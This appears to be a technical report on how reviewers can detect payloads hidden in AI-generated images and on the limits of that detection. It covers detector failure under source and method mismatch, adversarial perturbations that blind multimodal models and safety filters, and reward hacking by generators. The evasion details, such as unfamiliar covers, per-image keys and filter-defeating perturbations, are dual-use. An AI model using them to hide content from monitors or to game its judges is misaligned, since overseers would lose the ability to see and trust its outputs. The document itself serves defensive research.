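When the reviewer has none of these things, the fairest test of a detector uses hiding methods and images that were absent from its training. *Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding* (2026) trains its detector on 30,000 pictures of faces and tests it on general photographs with other hiding networks.

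### Can general multimodal models spot hidden content?

Multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, are an obvious choice for an AI assistant, but no published study seems to have measured their detection and false alarm rates on a mixture of cover and stego images.

The nearest evidence is a small trial in *Improving Cybercrime Detection and Digital Forensics Investigations with Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The researchers asked Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT to generate an image with a hidden message and a script to decode it. They loaded the images into the chatbots, which could not decode any of them. This is weak evidence about detection, because decoding a message is harder than noticing one, and the images may not have contained working messages.

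*VendorBench-100* (2026) tests whether such models can recognise deepfakes without special training. It gives seven models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, identical instructions and scores them with the same measures as specialised detectors. Even a high score for recognising deepfakes wouldn't show that a model can detect a payload in an image already known to be artificial.

A multimodal model that examines an image without tools will probably be poor at detecting hidden data. Many such models shrink large images before processing them, which usually averages neighbouring pixels, and Yousfi and colleagues found that early averaging hurt the performance of even a network retrained for steganalysis. A model that can run programs has a better chance, because it could extract the least significant bits, run a chi-square test or call a trained detector. Its answer would then depend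 mainly on the tool and on whether it interpreted the result correctly. A useful study would test models with and without tools on ordinary and stego outputs from the same generator.

### A million outputs and ten payloads

Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when payloads are rare. Suppose that ten of a million outputs contain a payload, and that a detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It flags 9.9 of the ten payloads on average, along with about 10,000 of the 999,990 clean outputs. The share of flags that are right is

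9.9 / (9.9 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.1%

or about one in a thousand. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, the whole list takes more than 800 hours.

Real detectors can do worse. The winning detector in the first ALASKA contest had a false alarm rate of 0.71% at a threshold that caught half of the stego images. In the same million outputs, it would find five payloads and raise about 7,100 false alarms.

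This problem doesn't show up in the usual measures. AUC doesn't depend on how rare payloads are. A detection rate of 99% at a false alarm rate of 1% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.9995 if the detector's scores follow two normal distributions with equal spread. F1 does depend on rarity, because it combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are right, but researchers usually calculate it on test sets with many stego images. This detector's F1 is 0.99 on a test set with equal numbers of covers and stego images, but about 0.002 on the million outputs.

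A more informative report gives the detection rate at a false alarm rate that reviewers can handle, and the number of flags to expect. For half of the flags in this example to be right, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.001%, or ten in a million.

Researchers also need to say how many clean outputs they tested, because a small test can't establish such a low rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on N independent covers, its actual false alarm rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.001% therefore takes about 300,000 clean outputs. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on the 19,000 test covers in *PENet+*, its actual rate could be as high as 0.016%, or about 160 false alarms per million covers.

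### Dividing the work between software and people

A fast detector takes only milliseconds per image, so a company can screen all its images. At ten milliseconds each, a million images take less than three hours. A flag at this stage should count as weak evidence about the source, and people shouldn't have to examine every flagged image.

The next step is to pool the results by source. Suppose the million outputs come from 1,000 accounts with 1,000 outputs each, and one account sent all ten payloads. A clean account gets about ten false alarms, while the sender's account gets about 20 flags. If the company investigates every account with 18 or more flags, it will catch the sender about three quarters of the time and will also investigate about 14 clean accounts. Staff then have about 15 accounts to review instead of 10,000 flagged images.

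This works much less well if the ten payloads come from ten different accounts, because each account would get only one extra flag. The calculation also assumes that false alarms are spread evenly across accounts. An account that mostly posts images of grass and gravel may always get more flags than one that posts logos, so the company should compare each account's flag rate with the rate for clean outputs of the same kind.

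A second detector can shorten the list further. If it also had a 1% false-alarm rate and its false alarms were independent of the first detector's, only about 100 of the 10,000 false alarms would remain, but detectors often make similar mistakes. The organisers of the first ALASKA contest compared entries by the 500 images each ranked most suspicious and the 500 each ranked least suspicious. Entries from one group in Shenzhen had more than 80% of these images in common, while the leading entry shared only about 35% with its three closest rivals. The second detector should therefore use a different method or different training data.

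Slow tests such as inversion are better run on a random sample from each source than only on images flagged by pixel-based screening, which often misses messages in the initial noise. The results can then be pooled, as Levecque and colleagues did with the lengths of the noise vectors. At 20 seconds per image, inverting 10,000 images takes one processor a little over two days.

Human reviewers can't perceive the payload, so they are most useful for judging the context. They can ask the developer whether a watermark explains the flags. They can also check whether the account had access to confidential data, who received the files, and whether the task required so many pictures. If they obtain the original files and the generation records, they may be able to compare the files directly with a clean copy.

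## Why do detectors fail on images from an unfamiliar source?

A payload usually changes an image less than ordinary processing does. Cameras, editing programs and image generators each leave their own fine noise patterns, and a detector learns which patterns are normal in its training images. On images from another source, it may mistake ordinary noise for a payload or miss a real one. Researchers call this loss of accuracy *cover-source mismatch*.

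### How processing changes the noise

The noise from a camera's sensor is nearly independent from one pixel to the next, but processing makes the noise in neighbouring pixels correlated. Denoising averages each pixel with its neighbours, so they share some of the same noise. Sharpening subtracts part of the neighbours' values from each pixel, which tends to push the noise in adjacent pixels in opposite directions.

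Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026), in *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, imitate these operations with two small filters. Suppose that the original noise has a variance of 1, and that a sender changes one pixel in ten by one brightness level after the filter has run. Ignoring rounding, the filters' weights give these figures:

| Processing | Correlation between adjacent pixels, no payload | Noise variance, no payload | Noise variance, with payload |
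|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Sharpening | −0.24 | 4.25 | 4.35 |

The payload adds 0.1 to the variance, while the choice of filter changes it by more than 4. A detector trained on denoised images might flag anything above 0.19, so it would flag every sharpened image. One trained on sharpened images might set its threshold at 4.30, so it would pass every denoised image, with or without a payload. Each would work well on its own source but be wrong half the time on the other.

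Real detectors use thousands of statistics, but they fail in much the same way. Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2022), in *Using Set Covering to Generate Databases for Holistic Steganalysis*, took raw photographs from one camera model, processed them in 243 ways and trained a simple detector on each version. Two of the versions differed only in how much denoising they used:

| Detector trained on | Error without denoising | Error with strong denoising |
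|---|---|---|
| Images without denoising | 5% | 77% |
| Images with strong denoising | 48% | 0.18% |

These payloads should have been easy to detect because they were unusually large, at 1.5 bits per pixel, but the detectors still failed because of the mismatch. Of the operations the researchers varied, denoising, sharpening and shrinking mattered most. They also note that differences in noise generally impair detection more than differences in subject. A detector trained on pictures of dogs may therefore work on cats from the same camera but fail on the same dogs after denoising.

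### SADBench

*Stego Battlefield* introduced SADBench in May 2026, a benchmark that measures how well detectors work on new covers and new hiding methods. It tests eight detectors against 12 methods, seven that hide a picture and five that hide text. The payloads are hateful memes and harmful instructions instead of random bits. The covers are 7,200 photographs from the second ALASKA contest and images from DIV2K, a smaller, high-quality collection.

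When the training and test images came from the same collection and used the same hiding method, the best detectors were nearly perfect. On the ALASKA photographs, SiaStegNet's F1 averaged 0.997 for hidden pictures and 0.969 for hidden text, and StegNet scored 0.001 lower on each. A detector based on a rich model averaged 0.796 for pictures and 0.581 for text. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on these balanced test sets.

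SRNet, a newer design, did no better than chance on four of the 12 methods, perhaps because it was trained on only about 5,000 cover images, far fewer than Chaumont thinks it needs. The best detectors easily caught HiDDeN and RoSteALS, but those results matter less than they seem to because neither method delivered a single complete text message.

The next table shows what happened to some of the detectors when the covers or the hiding method changed.

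| Detector | Training | Test | F1, matching test | F1, changed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XuNet | Baluja's network, ALASKA | Baluja's network, DIV2K | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| StegNet | Baluja's network, ALASKA | Baluja's network, DIV2K | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| SiaStegNet | CLPSTNet, DIV2K | CLPSTNet, ALASKA | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| SiaStegNet | HiNet, DIV2K | HiNet, ALASKA | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| StegNet | RoSteALS, ALASKA | RoSteALS, DIV2K | 1.00 | 0.98 |
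| StegNet | StegFormer | Baluja's network | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| SiaStegNet | HiDDeN | SteganoGAN | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| XuNet | CRoSS | HiNet | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The failures depended on the hiding method and on the direction of the change. Detectors of PRIS, another picture-hiding network, worked almost equally well on both collections. Detectors trained on hidden pictures and tested on hidden text, or the reverse, mostly failed, with average F1 scores between 0.10 and 0.30.

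HiNet and CLPSTNet changed their cover images less in ALASKA than in DIV2K, with PSNRs about 5 and 8 decibels higher, respectively. Detectors trained on DIV2K may therefore have failed on ALASKA because they had learned to detect larger changes. This doesn't explain the failures with Baluja's network, which changed its covers more in the collection where detectors missed its stego images.

The hiding method can change even when the covers stay the same, so this is a different problem from cover-source mismatch. Chaumont calls this problem stego mismatch and notes that a different payload size can also cause it.

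New covers affected the hiding methods less than the detectors. DeepMIH, the most accurate of the methods that hide pictures, lost less than 1 decibel of PSNR in both the stego image and the recovered picture. Training it took 153 hours, whereas each detector trained in half an hour or less and most needed about 1.5 milliseconds per image. The defender's main difficulty is therefore finding training images that resemble those under review, rather than getting enough computing power.

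### A lost signal or the wrong threshold?

An F1 near zero doesn't show that a detector has lost the signal. If it flags a share t of stego images and a share f of covers, and there are equal numbers of each, then

F1 = 2t / (1 + t + f)

An F1 of 0.02 means that the detector caught at most about 2% of the stego images. Random guessing would have caught half of them and scored 0.5. In SADBench's matching tests, even near-chance detectors, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.53, had F1 scores from 0.32 to 0.59. The detectors that collapsed were therefore labelling nearly every stego image as a cover, rather than guessing.

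Suppose a detector flags scores above 0.5, but on a new collection stego images score about 0.4 and covers about 0.1. The F1 would be zero, although the scores separate the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1. The reviewer could fix this by lowering the threshold, and would need only covers from the new source to choose the new one. But if covers and stego images both score about 0.1, no threshold will separate them.

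SADBench can't distinguish these cases because it reports AUC only for matching tests, and reports only F1 for tests with changed covers and methods. Its results show that a detector with a fixed threshold can fail almost completely.

The denoising experiment shows that mismatch can also reverse a detector's results, which a different threshold wouldn't correct. The detector had an error of 77% on equal numbers of covers and stego images, which means that it flagged covers 54 percentage points more often than stego images.

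### The test on social platforms

Social platforms also process uploaded images, which can damage the payload and make the images unfamiliar to the detector. SADBench tested this with ten DeepMIH images, uploading them to X, Instagram and Facebook, downloading them and trying to recover the hidden pictures. The pictures survived on X and Instagram, which added no further compression in this test, but Facebook's compression made them unrecoverable.

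Retraining DeepMIH with a simulation of Facebook's processing raised the PSNR of the recovered pictures from 9.8 to 20.9 decibels, which is still poor but may be enough to recognise the subject. A platform's current compression is therefore not a dependable defence against a sender who can study it.

Ten images per platform are too few to estimate the survival rate reliably. Even if the payload survived in all ten, the true rate could be as low as about 74%. The team also didn't test whether detectors could still find the payload. A detector trained on original files might fail on Facebook's versions because compression changes the noise in the images, so a reviewer who works from downloads should train the detector on downloads too.

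### AI-generated covers

Generated images have no sensor noise, but they have patterns of their own. In a latent diffusion model, the way the decoder fills in fine detail affects how neighbouring pixels relate to each other. Klier and Baier (2026) note in *Boon or Bane* that these patterns can link a picture to its generator. They also found that the noise in generated images isn't mainly additive (a layer on top of the picture), contrary to what earlier work had assumed. A detector that has learned how camera noise behaves may therefore misjudge an ordinary generated image.

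Few direct tests exist, but they point to the same problem. Aletheia, an open-source steganalysis toolkit, includes detectors trained on photographs. On diffusion-generated images with payloads from two common JPEG hiding methods, their total error was often close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Retraining them on generated images improved the results.

A generator can become an unfamiliar source to a detector without any visible change in its pictures. Its developer may replace the decoder, add a network that enlarges the output, or change how the service resizes and compresses files. Shrinking and sharpening cause some of the worst mismatch between sources of photographs, so they are likely to matter for generated images too.

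Even small changes in an image generator's settings can make hidden payloads harder to detect. In *GIFDL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) slightly changed how strongly the prompt guided Stable Diffusion and usually got nearly identical pictures. The pictures differed mostly in textured areas, where adaptive hiding methods also make their changes. Using this variation to disguise payloads raised the error of three detectors by an average of 3.3 percentage points compared with leading hiding methods. A reviewer who recreates an image to look for later changes therefore needs the exact settings, or harmless differences may look like a payload.

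Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Generation* that most detectors of AI-generated images soon become obsolete as generators develop. Steganalysis detectors look for a weaker signal, so they may be at least as sensitive to model updates. But no published study seems to have trained one on images from one family of generators and tested it on images from another, so we don't know how much accuracy they would lose.

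### When "stego" means "AI-generated"

If a detector is trained with photographs as covers and generated images as stego images, it may learn to recognise generated images instead of payloads. This appears to have happened when Zhu and colleagues mixed photographs into their covers. Such a detector would flag generated images that carry no payload.

SADBench's results for CRoSS may have the same flaw, because CRoSS generates a new picture with a diffusion model and the benchmark compares that picture with photographs. Several detectors reached an F1 of 1.000, and most remained nearly perfect when the photographs came from the other collection. Detectors scored lower on CRoSS when Zhu and colleagues took covers and stego images from the same generator, so the higher scores in SADBench probably come partly from detectors recognising diffusion output.

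The boundary between photographs and AI-generated images is also becoming less clear. JPEG AI, a compression format that became an international standard in February 2025, uses neural networks to rebuild photographs, and detectors of AI images may mistake the results for generated images. A fair test of a payload detector therefore uses covers and stego images that have gone through the same generator, decoder and compression.

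### Training on varied sources

The most obvious remedy is to train the detector on many kinds of covers. Researchers measure the remaining mismatch by the *regret*, which is the detector's error on the new source minus the error it would have had if trained on that source. If those errors are 34% and 24%, the regret is 10 percentage points.

In their 2022 study, Abecidan and colleagues tested this approach on Flickr photographs whose processing history they didn't know. Even a detector trained on Flickr images had an error of 24%. Training on 64,000 images that covered all 243 kinds of processing gave an error 18 points higher. The researchers then used an algorithm to choose a few kinds that together represented the rest. The best selection reduced the difference to 10 points with only about 11,000 images, while random selections of the same number of kinds averaged 17 points.

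The choice of sources can therefore matter more than the number of images. But the 10-point result was the best of five selections, and the other four had regrets of 13 to 18 points. That best selection also did worse than the full set on another collection of photographs, with a regret of 13 points compared with 6. Even the improved detector had a total error of about 34% on Flickr, so it would be of little use for judging individual images.

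### Choosing the nearest source

A reviewer with a batch of images from one source can instead look for the most similar training set. Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Data Geometry to Mitigate CSM in Steganalysis*, describe each image with 8,000 numbers. Images from one source vary mainly along certain directions in this 8,000-dimensional space, so the researchers compare the directions for two sources:

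distance = (sin²θ₁ + sin²θ₂ + … + sin²θₖ) / k

Here k is the number of directions in the smaller set, and the θs are the angles between the two sets. The distance is 0 if the directions coincide and 1 if they are all perpendicular. Payloads hardly affect the distance, so a reviewer can compute it without knowing which images contain one.

The researchers processed photographs in 1,000 ways and treated each version in turn as the unknown source, leaving out training sets almost identical to it. When they used this distance to choose the nearest remaining set, regret exceeded 5 points for only about 2% of the sources. When they compared the average image of each source instead, the figure was 14% to 20%. However, the new method needs enough images to find the directions. Regret exceeded 5 points for 3% to 5% of sources with 100 images, and for 24% to 45% with ten.

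A reviewer can also create a source closer to the unknown one by repeatedly adjusting how a program processes raw photographs. In 30,000 cases where the regret was above 20 points, this method reduced it to 5 points or less 88% of the time. But in all these tests, the unknown source used the same three operations that the researchers searched through. The results on real photographs were less encouraging.

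### Imitating the unknown source

TADA, a 2026 method by Abecidan and colleagues, learns to imitate the unknown processing. It applies a small filter to raw photographs, compresses them with the same JPEG settings as the images under review, and adjusts the filter until the residual noise in both sets has similar variances, correlations and overall distributions. A penalty discourages unrealistic pictures. The reviewer then hides known payloads in copies of the processed photographs and trains a detector on the pairs.

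In tests with the two filters from the start of this section, TADA reduced the regret from 50 to 2 points for denoising and from 27 to 0 for sharpening. The researchers then tried it on 500 photographs from each of three Flickr users with different cameras. The table gives the regrets in percentage points. The ranges for TADA cover batches containing only clean images, only stego images, or both.

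| Training method | Sony | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching only the JPEG settings | 37 | 30 | 45 |
| Nearest of eight sources | 27 | 17 | 48 |
| Mixture of the eight sources | 14 | 7 | 36 |
| Choosing one of the eight for each image | 27 | 0 | 35 |
| TADA | 7–9 | 6–9 | 24–27 |

TADA was the most consistent, but choosing a source for each image worked perfectly on the Nikon photographs, presumably because one of the eight sources was very similar to them. The nearest-source method did worse on the Canon photographs than matching the JPEG settings. It now had only eight sources to choose from, and none may have been close enough.

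A detector trained on the right source would have misclassified only 1% to 3% of these images, so even TADA left a large gap on the Canon photographs. The researchers also used large payloads and assumed that the reviewer knew the hiding method and payload size. TADA's single filter can't reproduce resizing or strongly non-linear processing. *Blind Data Adaptation to tackle Covariate Shift in Operational Steganalysis* (2024), which describes an earlier version, adds that the method doesn't work on a batch from several sources unless the reviewer first sorts the images into groups.

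Abecidan and colleagues tested TADA only on photographs. A generator's decoder is much more complicated than a small filter, so their results don't show that TADA could turn photographs into useful training covers for an image generator. A reviewer with access to the generator doesn't need to imitate it.

### Flagging unfamiliar images

If no suitable training set exists, software can at least warn that its answer may be unreliable. Chaumont suggests that the best solution may be to detect the mismatch and raise an alarm or withhold the decision. The two-classifier check by Lerch-Hostalot and Megías detects mismatch in whole batches of images, and the classifiers gave many more contradictory answers when the covers came from an unfamiliar source.

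Contradictions also became more common when the payload was smaller, even with familiar covers. A warning therefore shows that the detector is performing poorly, but the reviewer still has to find out whether the covers are unfamiliar or the payload is hard to detect.

A detector that withholds an answer when an image comes from an unfamiliar source avoids a false accusation but leaves the image unchecked. A sender could exploit this by always using unusual sources. Staff could examine these images instead, but a large service may receive too many for them to handle.

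### Can a developer avoid the problem?

A developer that checks its own model's outputs can largely avoid cover-source mismatch by training the detector on clean images from the same model version its customers use. The prompts, settings, image sizes and compression should also match normal use, and the developer should retrain the detector on new images after every update. If the service adds a watermark, the clean training images must contain it too, or the detector may treat the watermark as a payload.

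These images also let the developer choose a threshold and measure the false alarm rate without knowing how anyone might hide a message. But the measurement is valid only for files that haven't changed since they left the service. To cover pictures that a customer has edited or a platform has compressed, the developer has to apply similar changes to its clean images.

An unlimited supply of cover images doesn't solve stego mismatch, which occurs when a detector is used on a hiding method it wasn't trained on. StegNet's fall from 0.98 to 0.01 shows how little a detector trained on one method may learn about another. Training on several public methods should help a detector recognize those methods and similar ones. SADBench tested only detectors trained on one method at a time, so it doesn't show how much training on a mixture of methods would help with a new one.

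A sender's mistakes can make detection easier. *Deep learning is a good steganalysis tool when embedding key is reused* (2015) found that neural networks could detect payloads even when the cover images were unfamiliar, if the sender had used the same key for different images. Reusing a key can put the changes in the same positions each time, which gives the network a pattern that doesn't depend on the source. A careful sender would use a different key for each image or vary the positions.

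The developer can also test the recovered initial noise or subtract a recreated original from the image under review. Neither test requires examples of the hiding method. If the subtraction reveals a change, someone still has to determine whether a payload or ordinary editing caused it.

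## Can imperceptible changes fool the AI assistants that reviewers use?

Many reviewers rely on an *AI assistant*, a model that describes, scores or flags outputs for them. Changes that people can barely see or hear can cause these models to make serious mistakes. In one test, changing each colour value by at most two levels out of 255 made an open model answer nearly every question about the altered pictures incorrectly.

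### What an adversarial perturbation is

Researchers usually limit the size of an adversarial perturbation and look for the change within that limit that makes the model's error largest. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, define this change in a form that simplifies to

δ* = arg max L(x + δ), where no value of δ exceeds ε in size

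Here x is the image, δ is the change, and L is the model's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is. The limit ε applies to each colour value separately. Researchers usually write it as a fraction of the brightness range, so 8/255 means each value can change by up to eight levels. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer instead.

The limit is only a rough guide to what people can see. Changes of eight levels can lower the PSNR to 30 decibels, and a viewer might notice them in a clear sky. Some of the small changes tested at eight levels may therefore be visible.

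### Why small changes add up

A simple model might multiply each colour value in an image by a weight, either w or −w, and add up the results to get a score. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 colour values. If random noise moves each value up or down by one level, the changes mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about √150,528 × w, or 388w. If each change instead has the same sign as its weight, nothing cancels and the score moves by 150,528w, 388 times as far.

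A model can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still be very sensitive to an equally faint chosen pattern. The larger the image, the greater the pattern's effect relative to the noise's. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they behave roughly like one for very small changes. Anyone with the network's weights can calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss.

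A newer explanation is that the features a network represents often overlap because there are more of them than the network has dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*. A faint change to many overlapping features can then add up to a strong false signal for another one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested this in toy models and in ResNet18, a small image classifier, and concluded that superposition is at least one cause. The evidence from ResNet18 is weaker because the researchers could not control superposition directly in that network.

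A perturbation calculated for one model can also fool another. This *transfer* probably happens because models trained on similar data learn similar features. In artificial settings, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found that the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangement of features in two models became more similar. Transfer matters for reviewers because many assistants contain the same public component. CLIP, a network that turns images into lists of numbers that a language model can use, is part of many vision-language models and safety filters.

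### How much do error rates rise?

In *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), Malik, Shamshad and colleagues tested LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, with perturbations of three sizes. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) used a similar attack on a retrained version. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues tested models that judge how similar two images look, and also used them to recognise pornography by comparing each picture with labelled examples. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports a 2024 test of Llama Guard Vision, Meta's safety classifier.

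| Model and task | Largest change per value | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, questions about images (2025) | 2 levels | 57.8% | 1.5% |
| LLaVA, questions about images (2026) | 8 levels | 54.6% | 0% |
| DreamSim, which of two images is more like a third | 4 levels | 96.2% | 0.5% |
| CLIP, recognising unsafe images | 8 levels | 91.6% | 4.2% |
| LAION's filter, recognising unsafe images | 8 levels | 99.6% | 28.2% |
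| Llama Guard Vision, recognising harmful content | 8 levels | 79% | 30% |

People barely reacted to changes of two levels in the experiments of Veerabadran and colleagues.

The attack on LAION's filter, which screens a large public image collection, is the most realistic. The attacker had access to the CLIP network inside the filter but not to the classifier on top of it. An attacker with access to the whole filter could make it miss every unsafe image.

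Perturbations can also cause false alarms. Croce and colleagues changed harmless pictures to resemble unsafe ones, and the share that CLIP recognised as safe fell from 89.4% to 1.0%. Someone could use this method to overwhelm a review team with false alarms.

These results are mostly a worst case. The 2026 study used LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023, and the attackers had the weights of all or part of each model. The figures don't show how often a large commercial assistant fails when an attacker can only send it images.

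The evidence on speech assistants is more limited. *SARSteer* (2025) tried to make Qwen2-Audio, a model that answers spoken requests, comply with harmful ones. A calculated change of at most 0.005 to each audio sample, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1, gave a success rate of 24.4%, while random noise at least twice as strong gave 27.2%. Most of the successes were therefore probably due to the spoken requests themselves. A change of 0.005 is about 164 steps of a 16-bit recording, so listeners might hear it in a quiet passage.

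### High scores without an attacker

A generator can learn to mislead an automated judge even without an attacker. Developers often improve a generator by training it to score higher on a *reward model*, a network that predicts how people would rate an output. Training tends to produce any change that raises the score, even if it doesn't improve the output, which is called *reward hacking*. CycleGAN's training similarly produced faint signals that its second network could read.

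Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, measured how easily four programs that predict listeners' ratings of speech on a five-point scale can be fooled. They trained a small network to alter the compressed form of a recording by a fixed amount, using only the program's score as feedback. They counted an alteration as successful if the score rose by more than 0.3 points and at least one independent measure, such as intelligibility, got worse.

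| Quality predictor | Successes | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| NISQA | 89.6% | +0.95 |
| SSL-MOS | 20.5% | +0.19 |
| DNSMOS | 13.6% | +0.12 |
| UTMOS | 5.7% | +0.14 |

The successful changes to SSL-MOS's input may have been nearly inaudible. On average, they lowered UTMOS's score by only 0.004 points and DNSMOS's by 0.048. But both of these scores are automated too, and Alavi and Williamson ran no listening test.

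Training a noise-removal program to raise SSL-MOS's score increased the score by 0.26 points but lowered the ratio of speech to distortion by about 6 decibels. PESQ, a standard measure that compares processed speech with a clean original, fell by 0.23 on average, although the change varied widely between three training runs. The number of wrong words in automatic transcripts barely changed, so a reviewer who read only the transcripts would probably have missed the problem.

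Most other known cases are visible or audible:

| What training or selection rewarded | What went wrong | Could people perceive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted human preference for images | Garish colours, duplicated limbs, merged objects | Yes |
| HPSv3, a newer preference model | Garish colours and unnatural fine detail | Yes, in the published examples |
| A reward model for diffusion images | Unrequested people, drift towards a cartoon style | Yes |
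| PESQ alone | Distorted speech | Yes, it did very badly in a listening test |
| SSL-MOS | More distortion in cleaned-up speech | Probably, but nobody tested it |

The first three rows come from *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, *FAIL* (2026) and *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026). The fourth comes from *The PESQetarian* (2024), a deliberately extreme demonstration.

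Among image examples, faint noise comes closest to an imperceptible change. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes an analysis in which too much randomness during generation leaves noise in the picture, which a reward model may score as texture. A viewer might also mistake the noise for texture.

No published study seems to have shown a generator gaining reward through changes that people demonstrably couldn't perceive. Ordinary reward training doesn't require changes to be invisible, so a generator can take a visible shortcut whenever the judge fails to penalise it. Researchers also find these problems mainly by looking at the pictures, so they could easily miss a faint one. They could test for such cases by removing fine detail from the outputs and checking whether the reward falls much more than people's ratings do.

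Automated judges also miss faults that people see easily. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* compared scores for 202 pairs of pictures, where one picture in each pair had visible faults and the other didn't. HPS, a common preference model, scored the better picture higher in only 108 pairs, about as many as guessing would get right. The best existing model scored 68%, counting ties as half, and a judge designed for the task scored 80%.

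### Adversarial training

The most established defence is to calculate perturbations during training and teach the model to answer correctly despite them. Croce and colleagues retrained CLIP this way. Their version recognised 92.2% of unsafe images before the attack and 75.0% after it, compared with 4.2% for ordinary CLIP.

Results for question answering are weaker. Malik, Naseer and Khan replaced LLaVA's image network with one adversarially trained on a very large collection of images and captions, which raised accuracy under their strongest attack from zero to 25.9%. Adversarial training of the language part raised it further to 30.2%, but accuracy on unaltered images was 49.4%, compared with 54.5% for ordinary LLaVA. The same training on ordinary LLaVA left accuracy under attack at zero and lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 36.5%.

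The size of the changes used in training also matters. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), a version of LLaVA trained on changes of four levels named the right object in 38.7% of captions when an attacker made changes of 16 levels. Training on 16 levels raised this to 85.3%. Naming one object is an easier test than the questions Malik, Naseer and Khan used, so these figures can't be compared with theirs.

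Training against one kind of change may not help with another. Alavi and Williamson repeatedly attacked SSL-MOS and retrained it on the successful attacks. After two rounds, the success rate of new attacks of the same kind fell from 22.6% to 1.7%, but the success rate of attacks through a different audio codec rose from 6.5% to 14.1%. Retraining on random changes of the same size worked about as well as retraining on the successful attacks.

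### Ensembles

Combining several models helps little if the same perturbation can fool them all. DreamSim combines three image networks, yet its recognition of unsafe images fell from 95.6% to 5.4% under attack. Croce and colleagues had more success combining LAION's filter with their retrained CLIP. Together they recognised 91.0% of unsafe images under attack, compared with 28.2% and 82.8% separately. However, the combination also raised more false alarms, passing only 9.3% of harmless images that had been altered to look unsafe.

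Asking the same model several times takes fewer resources, though every version of the question still depends on the same altered image. In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) rephrase a question, split it into simpler ones and combine the answers, and report consistent gains. Malik, Naseer and Khan tried simpler changes to the prompt, such as warning the model about perturbations, and found only marginal gains for ordinary LLaVA under a strong attack.

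Combining reward models also makes reward hacking less likely. *SCORE* (2025) generated several sound clips for each request and kept the best. When it chose clips only by how well they matched the text, the match score rose by 10.8% but the quality score rose by only 1.4%. When it chose by both scores, the match score still rose by 10.8%, and the quality score rose by 10.6%. But for images, combining two rewards only partly solved the problem, because neither penalised distorted objects.

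### Input purification

*Purification* tries to remove the perturbation before the model sees the image. DiffPure, the best-known method, adds random noise to the image and uses a diffusion model to remove it. Too little noise leaves much of the perturbation in place, while too much destroys details the classifier needs. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) gives DiffPure's accuracy on ImageNet photographs:

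| Purification strength | Unaltered images | Images under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73.96% | 40.63% |
| 0.3 | 72.85% | 48.24% |
| 0.4 | 61.71% | 41.67% |

A defence's reported accuracy under attack often falls when someone designs an attack specifically for it. DiffPure's reported accuracy under attack was 70.64% on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, but *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that later tests found the benefit overstated. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) notes that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already shown in 2018 that a whole family of defences seemed robust only because of faulty tests.

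A simpler defence adds random noise to the image without removing it afterwards. Malik, Naseer and Khan found that this raised ordinary LLaVA's accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of the adversarially trained models, even when the attacker planned for the noise. But it failed against an attacker who knew every detail of the defence.

Purification is less reliable for speech. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) found that a noise-removal network failed to remove perturbations meant to confuse speaker recognition. General-purpose methods that didn't use knowledge of the attack also failed to restore the original speech.

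### What randomised smoothing guarantees

*Randomised smoothing* is unusual because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. The program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. If the model gives that answer for a share p of all possible noisy copies, no change shorter than R can alter the result:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values.

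The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the image, and changing the image moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, the model's answer changes at a flat boundary directly in the cloud's path. If 99% of the cloud is on the original side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the cloud's centre, or 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58 when σ = 0.25. Until the cloud has moved that far, more than half of it remains on the original side, so the majority answer stays the same.

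The guarantee holds against any attacker, but 0.58 is a very short distance for an image. Changing all 150,528 values by one level moves the image a distance of √150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.52.

| Change to a 224 by 224 colour image | Length | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| One level in 20,000 values | 0.55 | Yes |
| One level in half of the values, as in full least-significant-bit replacement | 1.08 | No |
| One level in every value | 1.52 | No |
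| Eight levels in every value | 12.2 | No |

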